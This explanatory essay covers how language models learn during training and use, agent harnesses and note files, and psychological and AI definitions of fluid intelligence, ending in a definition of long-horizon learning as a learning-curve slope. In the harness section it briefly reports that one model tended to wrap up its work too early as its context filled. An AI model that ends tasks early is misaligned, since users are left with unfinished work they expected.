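# Long-horizon fluid intelligence and online learning in humans and AI systems

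## How AI models learn, and when they stop

A new employee usually keeps getting better at an unfamiliar job for months, mostly by doing it. Does an AI system in the same job improve in the same way?

Long-horizon fluid intelligence is the ability to get better at an unfamiliar job over days to months by learning from one's own experience of it. Some AI forecasters think that people have far more of it than AI systems do, and that AI systems make up the difference with skills they acquired beforehand. Judging that view requires knowing where those skills come from and what happens to them once the system starts work. The systems are large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, together with the software that lets them act on a computer. They do nearly all of their lasting learning before anyone gives them a job.

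### Training

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine what the network does with any input. The model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA, has 550 billion weights and uses about 55 billion of them to process any one piece of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that the network works through examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm rather than a person adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

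The first stage, pretraining, uses an immense body of text. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. For a passage of T tokens, training tries to reduce the quantity

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. L would be zero only if the model had been certain of every token and right every time. For each weight, the algorithm works out whether a small increase would raise or lower L, and then moves the weight a little in the helpful direction. Doing well at this takes a good deal more than grammar, since a model that has picked up some mathematics will predict the next line of a proof better than one that has not.

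NVIDIA pretrained its model on 20 trillion tokens. The engineers chose the first 15 trillion mainly for variety and the last 5 trillion for quality. During the last 5 trillion, they cut the step size to a hundredth of its peak so that the weights gradually settled. Pretraining a leading model generally takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

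The result can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, first on worked examples. NVIDIA's examples included about 370,000 conversations in which another AI model carried out tasks at a computer's command line. Developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a programming problem that comes with tests, the model writes several solutions, a program runs the tests on each, and an algorithm changes the weights so that solutions like the passing ones become more likely.

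NVIDIA had its model attempt each problem 16 times and used a method that compares the attempts with one another. If 4 of the 16 pass and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. In the basic form of the method, each passing attempt then counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before some rescaling. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The practice material included mathematics, code, software engineering, web search, office work and command-line use. The engineers capped each attempt at 48,000 generated tokens, and later at 64,000, which is short compared with a real job. Where no program can check an answer, as with the tone of a chat reply, developers can instead reward the answers people prefer.

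### Why the weights usually stay fixed

The weights normally stop changing once the developer releases the model. The model then computes new tokens from the ones it is given without changing its weights, so they are the same after it has answered a million questions about tax as they were before the first.

*Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that store what they learn outside the model, attributes the prevalence of fixed weights to the expense and complexity of updating them continually. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is losing the evidence gathered about a model. Between its release and retirement, a model accumulates test results, integration checks, outside approvals and reviews by people who have deliberately tried to make it misbehave, all of which refer to one set of weights. If the weights change, those records describe a different model. This obstacle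 will probably last longer than the expense of updating, because cheaper chips would not make an old review valid for a new model.

A developer typically serves many customers from the same weights, so a lesson trained into them from one company's work would reach all the others unless the developer kept a separate copy or add-on for each. Training a network on something new can also damage its existing abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

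A model's weights can still change after release. Developers train released models further and bring out new versions, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys experimental methods that change some weights during use. The paper also notes that even researchers in continual learning, who try to make AI systems keep learning without losing what they know, long assumed that the learning would happen in a dedicated stage before release. That assumption still mostly holds in ordinary commercial use, where information a system picks up while working for one customer reaches the weights only if the developer collects it and trains on it.

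### Learning from the input

A model with fixed weights can still change its behavior in response to information in its current input. This is called in-context learning. If a user tells the model that a "blue ticket" at their company means a refund of more than $500, it will sort the next batch of tickets accordingly. If the user shows it three records in an unusual format, it will usually put a fourth in the same format. In-context learning works immediately, often from a single example, but lasts only as long as the information remains in the input.

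The input has a maximum size. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding system, defines the context window as the largest number of tokens a model can use in one call, including both input and output. NVIDIA's model has a context window of a million tokens, and Anthropic lists the same size for its current Claude models. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 English words, the length of several long novels, but only a twenty-millionth of the text on which NVIDIA pretrained its model.

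Models also use a full context window less well than a nearly empty one. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that all models recall details less accurately as the input grows, though the decline is gradual and gentler in some models than in others. Anthropic suggests two causes. First, every token can affect every other, so n tokens form n² pairs, or a trillion pairs in a window of a million tokens. Second, most of the texts that models train on are much shorter than a million tokens. The size of the effect keeps changing. Anthropic also found that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, retrieved details from long inputs substantially better than its predecessor.

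### The harness

A model on its own only turns input into output. To fix a bug, it needs software, called a harness, that opens files and runs commands for it. A model working inside a harness is an agent, which Anthropic briefly defines as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model).

In the loop Bolin describes, the harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to show the contents of a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

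The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness sends the entire conversation so far in each round. This is why the model seems to remember a long chat. (The provider can reuse earlier calculations when the beginning of the prompt has not changed, which saves computing time but adds no knowledge.) The prompt therefore grows with every step and eventually approaches the context window's limit.

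At that point many harnesses replace the conversation with a summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary itself, keeping design decisions, unsolved bugs and details of the current work while dropping repetitive tool output. The harness then reloads up to five recently changed files, though it restores only the name and location of a long file. The summary may leave out something that turns out to matter later. Hou and colleagues cite a case in which an agent undoes a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. A harness can instead clear the window completely and start a new agent with a handover document. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too early as the window filled, and dropped the practice when a later model largely stopped doing so.

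Summaries keep one session going, but a large context window does not help carry information into the next. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of agents on long tasks, that a system can take in a huge amount at once and still begin every session blank. To carry anything over, the harness has to save it, usually in text files, and put it back into the input later. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code starts each session by loading files of instructions that people have written and files of notes that the model wrote during earlier sessions.

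### One day in an unfamiliar codebase

Suppose an agent starts fixing bugs on Monday in a company's billing software, which appears nowhere in its training data. By evening it has read several hundred files and fixed six bugs. It has also learned that the tests fail unless a certain database is running, and that the odd rounding of invoice totals is intentional, because a large customer's accounting system expects it. A supervisor has corrected how the agent names things. Wrong totals in different parts of the software have mostly come from the currency conversion code.

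If the agent starts fresh on Tuesday, its context window is empty, but its weights are the same as on Sunday, so its general programming skill is unchanged. The six repairs and any comments it wrote are still in the code. It has to find out everything else again. The database will take it a few minutes, with the help of an error message. The rounding rule could cause much more trouble, because the agent may well "correct" it and learn of the mistake when the customer complains.

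Notes give the agent a better start on Tuesday. Anthropic says Claude Code's notes cover the user's preferences and corrections, decisions that the code does not reveal, and where to look for outside information, so the naming advice and the reason for the rounding should both be kept. The notes leave out whatever the model could work out again from the code, including its overall structure and how particular bugs were solved, so the lesson about currencies may or may not be kept. The harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, whichever comes first, and the model opens more detailed files when it needs them. All of this reaches the model as input, so using it is again in-context learning, and a note doesn't help if the agent fails to open or apply it. Notes can still make a large difference. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights stored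 verdicts and corrections from its earlier work. With these notes, Mistral Large, one of the models in the study, succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as it did with a fixed set of reference documents.

Now suppose the company trains the model overnight on Monday's work. On Tuesday the context window is empty again, and there may be no notes. But when a report of a wrong total comes in, the model is more likely to check the currency code first, because the training changed its weights. Whether that tendency is good depends on which of Monday's attempts the company trained it on.

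Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small models make purchases in a simulated online shop, 30 tasks a day, and trained them each night on the attempts that a judge accepted as successes. Training changed a small set of added weights and left the base model fixed. When the model judged its own attempts, it improved at first and then got worse. In another version, a separate model judged the attempts from customers' reactions. It counted polite thanks after a failed purchase as approval, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night. Across 97 two-week runs, models with a larger share of failed attempts in their training data tended to end up worse (rank correlation −0.81).

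These models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, hundreds of times fewer than NVIDIA's, and their customers were simulated, so the figures may not carry over to a large model in a real company. The underlying difficulty should still carry over. For example, if a repair passed every test on Monday but broke the rounding rule, that night's training would still treat it as a success.

An engineer who spent the same Monday on the same software would have read far fewer files and perhaps fixed two bugs instead of six. Overnight she forgets most of the file names. But on Tuesday she still remembers the rounding rule, probably along with the conversation in which someone explained it, and nobody had to choose which parts of her day to train her on or what to put in a notes file. She may also have a vague distrust of the currency code that would be hard to explain in a note to a colleague and might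 be partly wrong. She will have revised some of that impression by lunchtime, because every bug she works on teaches her something about the next one. Learning this way, from each result while doing the work, is called online learning.

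## Fluid intelligence and accumulated skill

On that Monday, the agent fixed six bugs in the billing software and the engineer fixed perhaps two. The agent fixed more mostly because of what it already knew about programming, but that knowledge helps less with a rounding rule that only one company uses. Since the 1940s, psychologists have treated fluid intelligence and accumulated skill, which they call crystallized intelligence, as separate abilities. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems for which one has no ready-made knowledge or method. Accumulated skill is the knowledge and methods that one acquired earlier and now applies.

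### Cattell and Horn

*Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence* (Ghisletta and Lecerf, 2023) traces the distinction between fluid and crystallized ability to a 1943 paper on testing adults by the psychologist Raymond Cattell. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) reprints the main passage, in which Cattell describes fluid ability as a general power to see relations between things, new or old, that grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits "long established in a particular field, originally through the operation of fluid ability", which no longer take insight to use. For example, a child uses fluid ability to work out 7 × 8, but recalling the answer as an adult uses crystallized ability. Cattell thought that every intelligence test measures a mixture of the two, with fluid ability dominating in childhood and crystallized abilities determining the peaks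 of adult performance.

Much of this came from Donald Hebb, who tested patients after brain surgery. Hebb observed that a healthy child's abilities mature at about the same rate, so one overall level describes the child fairly well, but that brain injury can affect some abilities more than others. One man who had lost part of his right temporal lobe scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on nonverbal tests. Another patient's IQ rose from 83 to 94 after an operation on both frontal lobes to treat epilepsy, which may have lowered the earlier score. Hebb and the surgeon, Wilder Penfield, suspected that the tests were missing the damage. They proposed looking for it in how patients learned in social situations and adapted to drastic changes in their surroundings.

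John Horn, a former student of Cattell's, extended the theory to more than two abilities. In 1966 he and Cattell published test results from which Schneider (2025) re-analyzed the scores of 297 people in *Horn & Cattell (1966)*. The re-analysis used factor analysis, which identifies groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. When the analyst chooses two groups, the original fluid and crystallized pair appears. With three, speed separates from both. With four, visual ability splits off from fluid reasoning, and with five, speed on simple tasks splits from ease of retrieval from memory. Psychologists later merged this line of work with John Carroll's into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which many modern intelligence tests follow.

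Horn also had a puzzle that shows the difference. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe. Half of the others are barefoot, and the rest wear two shoes. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who has learned algebra can write x for the number of one-legged patients and add x to 2 · (100 − x)/2, which gives 100. A boy who has never seen algebra may notice that a barefoot patient and a patient in two shoes average one shoe each, the same as a one-legged patient, and also get 100.

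In people the two abilities tend to go together, and Cattell later proposed a reason. HMH's *Cognitively Speaking* (2005), a test publisher's newsletter, recounts that he at first gave the two equal standing, but by 1963 saw fluid ability as something like a person's true, innate intelligence, which the person invests in experience to produce particular skills. Two pupils who take the same lessons have the same chance to invest, and the one who grasps new relations faster will usually leave with a larger vocabulary and better algebra. The correlation therefore depends on people having roughly comparable lessons and lifespans.

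### Chollet's formula

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed a definition of intelligence that applies to machines as well. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined it as efficiency in acquiring skill. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks that nobody told them about in advance, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. The formula for intelligence over a chosen range of tasks is

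I = Avg over T of { ω(T) · θ(T) · Σ p(C) · GD(T, C) / [P(T) + E(T, C)] }

Here T is a task, θ(T) is the skill level that counts as solving it, and ω(T) is the value one places on solving it. C is a course of practice that brings the system to that level, p(C) is the probability that the system goes through it, and the sum runs over all such courses. Courses that don't bring the system to that level add nothing, so a system that learns a task only some of the time gets a lower score.

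The other three terms measure information by the length of computer programs. H(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can use y for free. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task at the required level, M₀ the system before practice, Mₜ the system at step t of practice, and dₜ the data it receives at that step. R is the shortest program that handles all the practice situations perfectly. Then:

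- Priors: P = [H(S) − H(S | M₀)] / H(S). This is the share of the solution that the system already contains at the start. Knowledge irrelevant to the task hardly counts.
- Experience: E = Σ [H(S | Mₜ) − H(S | Mₜ, dₜ)] / H(S). This adds up the relevant information in each step of practice that is still new to the system. If a fast learner has everything it needs after 10 steps, the next 90 add nothing to its total, while a slow learner that needs all 100 accumulates experience throughout.
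- Generalization difficulty: GD = H(S | R, M₀) / H(S). This is the share of the solution that one would still have to write, given the starting system and a perfect program for the practice situations. It is zero if the program that was best in practice also works in the test.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is labeled "false" and the point 0.15 is labeled "true", so the short rule "true if above zero" fits both. The rule fails on a new point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. To prepare for unfamiliar cases, a learner may need to keep details that it didn't need in training.

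For a worked example, suppose that two systems, Novice and Veteran, learn an unfamiliar card game. The shortest program that plays it well has 1,000 bits. Novice starts with 100 of these bits, such as what a suit is. Veteran starts with 600, because its developer trained it on a closely related game. Both play the same practice hands, which give each of them 400 bits of new and relevant information. A program that was perfect on those hands would supply 300 bits that neither had at the start, leaving 600 bits to find for Novice and 100 for Veteran. Both reach exactly the required win rate. Setting ω · θ to 1 and assuming only one possible course of practice, the formula gives:

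| | Novice | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | equal | equal |
| Priors, P | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Experience, E | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Generalization difficulty, GD | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Intelligence, GD / (P + E) | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The systems play equally well, but Novice's intelligence on this task is twelve times Veteran's, because Veteran's head start doubles the denominator and cuts the generalization difficulty to a sixth.

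Nobody can do this calculation for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output. The formula is more useful as a guide to comparing systems fairly, by how much each knew beforehand and how much practice it needed to reach the same level of skill. Chollet does not present it as the only correct definition. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, object that learning is only one of many parts of human intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, but accepts such efficiency as a sign of it.

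One of Chollet's simplifications matters more than these objections for learning a job over months. The formula assumes that a system carries nothing over from one task to the next, but an employee's third month is valuable mainly because of what she retains from the first two. Chollet notes that one could extend the formula to learning across a lifetime.

### What exam scores reveal about people and machines

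If skill and intelligence can differ this much, a high exam score may mean something different for an AI system than for a person. The argument has five steps:

1. A candidate can answer a question by having learned the answer or method beforehand, or by working it out during the exam.
2. People have limited time to study and forget much of what they study, so nobody can prepare for everything.
3. Among people with similar chances to prepare, a high score therefore usually means that someone learned quickly, reasoned well in the exam, or both, and each of these draws on fluid ability.
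4. AI developers can give a model vastly more practice than any person could get, and the model retains a great deal of it.
5. A high score by an AI system is therefore much weaker evidence of fluid ability than the same score by a person.

The difference in step 4 is very large. NVIDIA's model trained on 20 trillion tokens, or very roughly 15 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 340,000 years to read that many. If we assume, crudely, that skill equals efficiency times experience, a student who scores 80 after 200 hours of study has gained 0.4 points an hour. A classmate who scores 60 after the same 200 hours has gained 0.3, so their scores rank their efficiency correctly. A machine that scores 80 after the equivalent of two million hours has gained only 0.00004 points an hour, which can't be worked out from its score alone.

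Developers can also build the solution into a program directly. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests, using a method its programmer had worked out and coded. Chollet credits the intelligence in such cases to the programmer. Gignac and Szodorai would call such success artificial achievement or expertise, and in 2024 they judged that the evidence supported describing AI systems in those terms more than it supported calling them intelligent.

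Step 3 is only roughly true even of people. A well-tutored child can outscore a brighter one, and Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between people's intelligence and how much they usually engage in intellectual activity. Step 4 is strongest for subjects that many people have written about, and weak for one company's billing software. The conclusion also removes only one reason for crediting a model with fluid ability. A model could have both an enormous stock of skill and a strong ability to work things out, and its exam scores would look much the same. Forecasters who call current models mostly crystallized need further evidence from tests where preparation helps less.

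### A lookup table, a chess engine and a trained explorer

Chollet's formula assigns zero intelligence to a table that lists every exam question beside its answer, even though the table would score 100% on the exam, because the whole solution is there at the start and nothing remains to generalize. A harder case is a table that adds questions and answers from experience and answers each new question with the stored answer to the most similar old one. This table learns, and with enough recorded play it could master any video game. But more data never makes it better at generalizing, because its rule for judging similarity stays the same. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were much like this table, but allowed that later ones might generalize more strongly.

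Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, calculated good moves in positions that nobody had recorded, which sounds like Cattell's fluid ability. Yet its programmers had supplied the method, and it could not have learned to play another game. If intelligence only requires handling new positions, Deep Blue was highly intelligent. But Gignac and Szodorai require a new goal, ideally a type of question that the candidate did not know existed. Deep Blue does not meet that requirement, because winning at chess was the one goal it was built for.

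Skill learned through practice is not proof of fluid intelligence either. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, practiced for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

The hardest case to classify is a model that has learned how to explore. Suppose developers train a model on thousands of small games until it routinely tries each control, notes what changes, guesses a rule and chooses its next move to test the guess. It then takes ten minutes to master a game unlike any it trained on. One could call the routine accumulated skill, because the model learned it in training, or fluid intelligence, because it works where the model has no ready-made solution.

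Chollet separates assumptions about how to learn, which count as intelligence itself, from knowledge about the world, which a fair test should control for. He acknowledges in a footnote that the boundary is subjective, because knowledge also helps with learning. His formula counts only information about the solution to the particular game as priors. A habit of trying every control contains almost no such information, so it adds little to the model's priors while reducing the practice it needs. Knowing that keys usually open doors would add more. By this definition, training can make a system more intelligent if it instills habits that work on tasks the developers did not foresee. The definition does not establish how well habits learned in ten-minute games serve someone three months into a job.

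The same definition raises the question of whether to measure the intelligence of a model or of the process that trained it, since the two results could be quite different. Chollet attributes intelligence to the process that produces a skilled program. Taken strictly, this would make the developer's training process the learner and a released model with fixed weights its product. But a released model also learns from its input, as the blue-ticket example showed, so it is partly a learner too.

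### Can trained skill be real reasoning?

Cases like the explorer may cast doubt on the distinction. HMH places ability tests and achievement tests on a single scale, from tasks with little novelty to tasks with a lot, and cites similar scales from a long line of psychologists, including Cattell. No test is entirely free of earlier learning. Even the boy who solved the shoe puzzle without algebra knew how to count and what an average was.

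A skill learned through training can also be reasoning in the ordinary sense. A student whose teacher drilled her to look for a counterexample before attempting a proof is still reasoning when she does so. A model may have learned the same habit from millions of rewarded attempts, and if it then proves something that nobody had proved before, it cannot have memorized the proof. A model's training data therefore does not establish that it is only retrieving.

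A defender of the distinction can accept all of this, because a difference of degree can still be large and worth measuring. The important measures are how performance changes as tasks become less like what a system has practiced, and how much new experience the system needs to recover. Two models that reason equally well about competition mathematics could differ widely in both respects. To compare them, a tester could reword the problems, then change the rules, and finally give both models a kind of work that neither has seen. This reply seems right, but accepting it means that nobody can classify a capability as fluid or crystallized from its origin alone.

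### Profiles based on human abilities

Psychologists handle such mixtures by testing many abilities separately, and AI researchers have borrowed the approach. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It assigns 10 points out of 100 to each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). Several newer generations of models have come out since, so these scores don't cover the latest ones.

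| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Total for all ten abilities | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 for everything else. That pattern fits a system with a lot of accumulated skill. Its gains over the earlier model fit that description less well, because 19 of the 30 added points came from outside those three areas, including 7 from reasoning about new problems. Neither model got the one point for adaptation, which requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback.

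A system earns points for long-term memory storage by recalling an address from earlier in the day, the ending of a novel drafted the day before, or a formatting standard discussed that week. Hendrycks and colleagues regard huge context windows as a "capability contortion", in which one strength covers for a missing ability, and expect them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They also warn against relying on the total score, because a system could score 90 with zero for storage and still be badly limited by a kind of amnesia.

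*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a different scheme with ten faculties, including learning, memory, reasoning and planning-related "executive functions". Evaluators would give AI systems tasks that developers have never seen, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, and report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. The paper contains no scores for real systems, and its three sample profiles are hypothetical.

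The two schemes could give different results for an agent that keeps notes. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, whatever the mechanism, and want evaluators to test the whole system with its built-in tools. An agent that saves an address to a file and reads it the next day could therefore get credit for remembering it. Burnell and colleagues accept that tools can obscure what a test measures, and they want the human participants to have the same tools.

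Their scheme also separates learning from memory. A system that takes in a correction but loses it days later has learned it but failed to remember it. Learning includes getting better at a skill through practice, which is closer to what a new employee does than recalling an address is. Burnell and colleagues think AI systems should be able to learn in this way and retain the results over time, but they list learning among the areas where existing tests leave large gaps.

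## What long-horizon fluid intelligence is

The phrase "long-horizon fluid intelligence" comes from a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers and forecasters write. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, started it with a short post about why language models can seem very smart yet be unable to automate hard jobs. Greenblatt attributed this to the models' reliance on accumulated skill, much of it specific to one field, but did not conclude that extremely powerful AI was far off.

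The post also split fluid intelligence by timescale. Short-run adaptation means working out an unfamiliar situation within minutes or hours. Over longer periods, Greenblatt suggested, fluid intelligence may amount to sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves per unit of experience. He judged AI systems to be relatively stronger at short-run adaptation. Other participants argued with him about the causes, but one agreed that "long-horizon fluid intelligence / sample-efficient online learning" seemed to be a real difference between people and AI systems. Measuring this ability requires a stricter definition than a forum discussion does.

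### The slope of a learning curve

Suppose one plots a worker's weekly output against the number of weeks she has spent in the job. The height of the line at the left edge shows the skill she brought with her, and the slope shows how much each further week adds. Long-horizon fluid intelligence is that slope, measured over days to months and compared between learners who start at the same height. If y(n) is performance after n weeks of experience, the average slope over the first N weeks is

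g = [y(N) − y(0)] / N

Chollet's formula measures how much experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill, while the slope measures how much skill it gains from a given amount of experience.

Two hypothetical workers show how much this can matter. A produces 70 units a week from the first day and never improves. B starts at 40 units a week, and her rate rises steadily by 2.5 units a week every week. After t weeks her rate is 40 + 2.5t, which reaches 70 at week 12. By then she has produced 180 fewer units than A in total, and she needs another 12 weeks to catch up. Their totals are equal when 40t + 1.25t² = 70t, which gives t = 24.

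| After week | A's weekly rate | B's weekly rate | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70 | 55 | 420 | 285 |
| 12 | 70 | 70 | 840 | 660 |
| 24 | 70 | 100 | 1,680 | 1,680 |
| 36 | 70 | 130 | 2,520 | 3,060 |

An employer should hire A for a six-week contract but B for a permanent position. A one-day trial would favor A in both cases. A and B start at different levels, but B keeps improving after she passes 70, so A's flat line can't be explained by a limit on how well the job can be done.

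Real learning curves flatten, so how long someone keeps improving matters as well as how fast. If B leveled off at 80 in week 16, her total would not match A's until week 32, and if she leveled off at 65, it never would. The rate at which someone improves in the first month may therefore be a poor guide to how they do in the sixth.

A's constant 70 could also describe an AI agent that learns all day and loses everything overnight. Suppose it starts each morning at a rate of 60 units a week and climbs steadily to 80 by evening, so that it averages 70 every week. It adapts well in the short run but has no long-run slope, and a test that lasted one afternoon would show only the improvement within that day.

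Saving each day's progress might not turn that agent into B. It would start Tuesday at 80, but it might not keep improving as fast as it did on Monday, because the easy lessons tend to come first. Some lessons also take weeks to appear. If a mistake in the billing software shows up only when the company closes its books for the quarter, the agent cannot learn from it on Monday, however quickly it adapts.

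### Equal skill, and whose experience

Two learners who perform equally badly on the first day may differ greatly in how prepared they are. People seem to learn to drive with extraordinary sample efficiency, in about thirty hours, but Samuel Knoche argued in an online exchange about self-driving cars that new drivers are adding a little training to a "roughly two decade-long pretraining run". A seventeen-year-old already knows how objects move and what a child chasing a ball is likely to do. Similarly, an accountant who is new to the billing software may start no better than a colleague but improve faster because she can connect each correction to something she already knows, so her rate of improvement partly reflects accumulated skill.

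A tester can deal with this by matching learners on relevant background as well as first-day scores, or by choosing work that nobody has much background in. The research group Epoch AI took the second approach in its *Earthborne Rangers benchmark*, which uses an obscure game as a stand-in for tasks such as learning a new job. Epoch AI wanted a game that AI systems would play poorly at first, but with no obvious obstacle to their improving. An obscure game only reduces the problem, because players still differ in what they know about games in general.

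The slope also depends on whether the horizontal axis measures time or experience. AlphaZero, a board-game program from DeepMind, learned much less from each game than a person does, but it played against itself so quickly that it became superhuman within hours. Its slope was steep per hour but shallow per game. Progress per hour matters when a system can generate unlimited practice. But an agent learning from a company's quarterly book closings gets only four a year. Most experience specific to one workplace is similarly scarce, so the definition uses experience rather than time.

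The experience also has to be the learner's own. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. That may well be true, but the biologist learned the skill in the course of her work, whereas a team would have to train the model. Under the slope definition, that training would raise the model's starting skill but might leave its slope unchanged. Patel thinks that most jobs require more skills like this, specific to one company or situation, than people realize, and that human labor is valuable because workers take so little effort to train.

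AI systems complicate the idea of one's own experience, because many copies can work at once and share what they learn. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Patel's suggestion that pooling the experience of all copies across the economy could set off an intelligence explosion without any new algorithms. Suppose 50 copies each work for a week, and their pooled lessons raise every copy's output by 5 units. That is 5 units per calendar week, twice B's gain, but only 0.1 units per week of experience. An employer who can afford 50 copies may care only about the gain per calendar week, but a comparison of sample efficiency with B has to use the gain per week of experience.

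### What it is easily confused with

In "long-horizon fluid intelligence", the horizon is the period of learning, and the individual tasks can be short. Chen and colleagues instead define a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it takes to complete. By their definition, an agent that converts 10,000 old invoices to a new format, using a method it knew at the start, has completed a long-horizon task. But if it handles the last invoice no better than the first, it has learned nothing and its slope is zero. A call-center worker spends only five minutes on each call, yet she may keep getting better at them for months.

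Chen and colleagues distinguish the amount of input a model can handle from the horizon, which is a property of the task. A model might take in a 700-page tax code at once and find the one clause that applies to a customer, but it has had no experience from which to improve. A large context window could help with learning if it held months of work records and the model could draw the right lessons from them.

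Recalling past conversations is closer to learning, but an agent can recall them without learning from them. For example, an agent might be able to quote accurately from complete transcripts of its last six searches for the cause of wrong invoice totals. All six started in the tax module and ended in the currency conversion code. If the agent starts its seventh search in the tax module too, it has learned nothing useful about where to look.

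Higher reliability at each step can improve performance on long tasks so much that it is easy to mistake for learning. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. At 95% per step, an agent completes 5 steps 77% of the time but 50 steps only about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes 5 steps 95% of the time and 50 steps about 61% of the time. The more reliable agent finishes nearly eight times as many of the 50-step tasks, though neither agent learns during the task.

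The number of steps an agent can complete depends on the chance of success required. At 99% reliability per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps but a 90% chance of completing only 10. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* makes a similar point about real systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time, and demanding higher reliability can shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold. To tell learning from reliability, a tester has to compare early attempts with later ones. An agent at 99% may have climbed from 95% over a month by learning not to repeat its mistakes, or it may have been that reliable on the first day.

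Continual learning, in the research field's traditional sense, is mostly about not forgetting. Hou and colleagues give the standard formulation. A model trains on tasks 1, 2, 3 and so on, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. After task k, it should keep the total

Σ E[Lᵢ], for i = 1 to k

as low as possible, where Lᵢ is its loss, or error, on task i. A model that learned to process Spanish, French and German invoices one after another, and could still do all three, would do well by this standard even if each language had taken a hundred thousand examples. Nothing in the sum rewards getting there with fewer. Conversely, an engineer may forget most of her last employer's software while learning her new employer's very quickly.

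The two abilities overlap, since nobody can build on the first week's lessons after forgetting them. Researchers also want a model to stay flexible enough to learn, because freezing its weights would prevent all forgetting but also prevent learning. The popular meaning of "continual learning" is broader. Patel and Mowshowitz use it for learning on the job as people do, which is close to long-horizon fluid intelligence. A company that announces progress on continual learning could therefore mean either that its model forgets less or that it picks up new work faster.

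"Online learning" also has a narrower meaning in mathematics. In each round, a learner chooses an option xₜ and then finds out how much loss every option would have caused. Its regret after T rounds is its own total loss minus the total loss of the best single option in hindsight:

R(T) = Σ ℓₜ(xₜ) − min over x of Σ ℓₜ(x)

One standard method keeps a weight for each option and shifts weight toward those that have done well. With N options and losses between 0 and 1, its expected regret over T rounds is at most √(T · ln N / 2), even if an opponent chooses the losses. For 10 options and 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 34.

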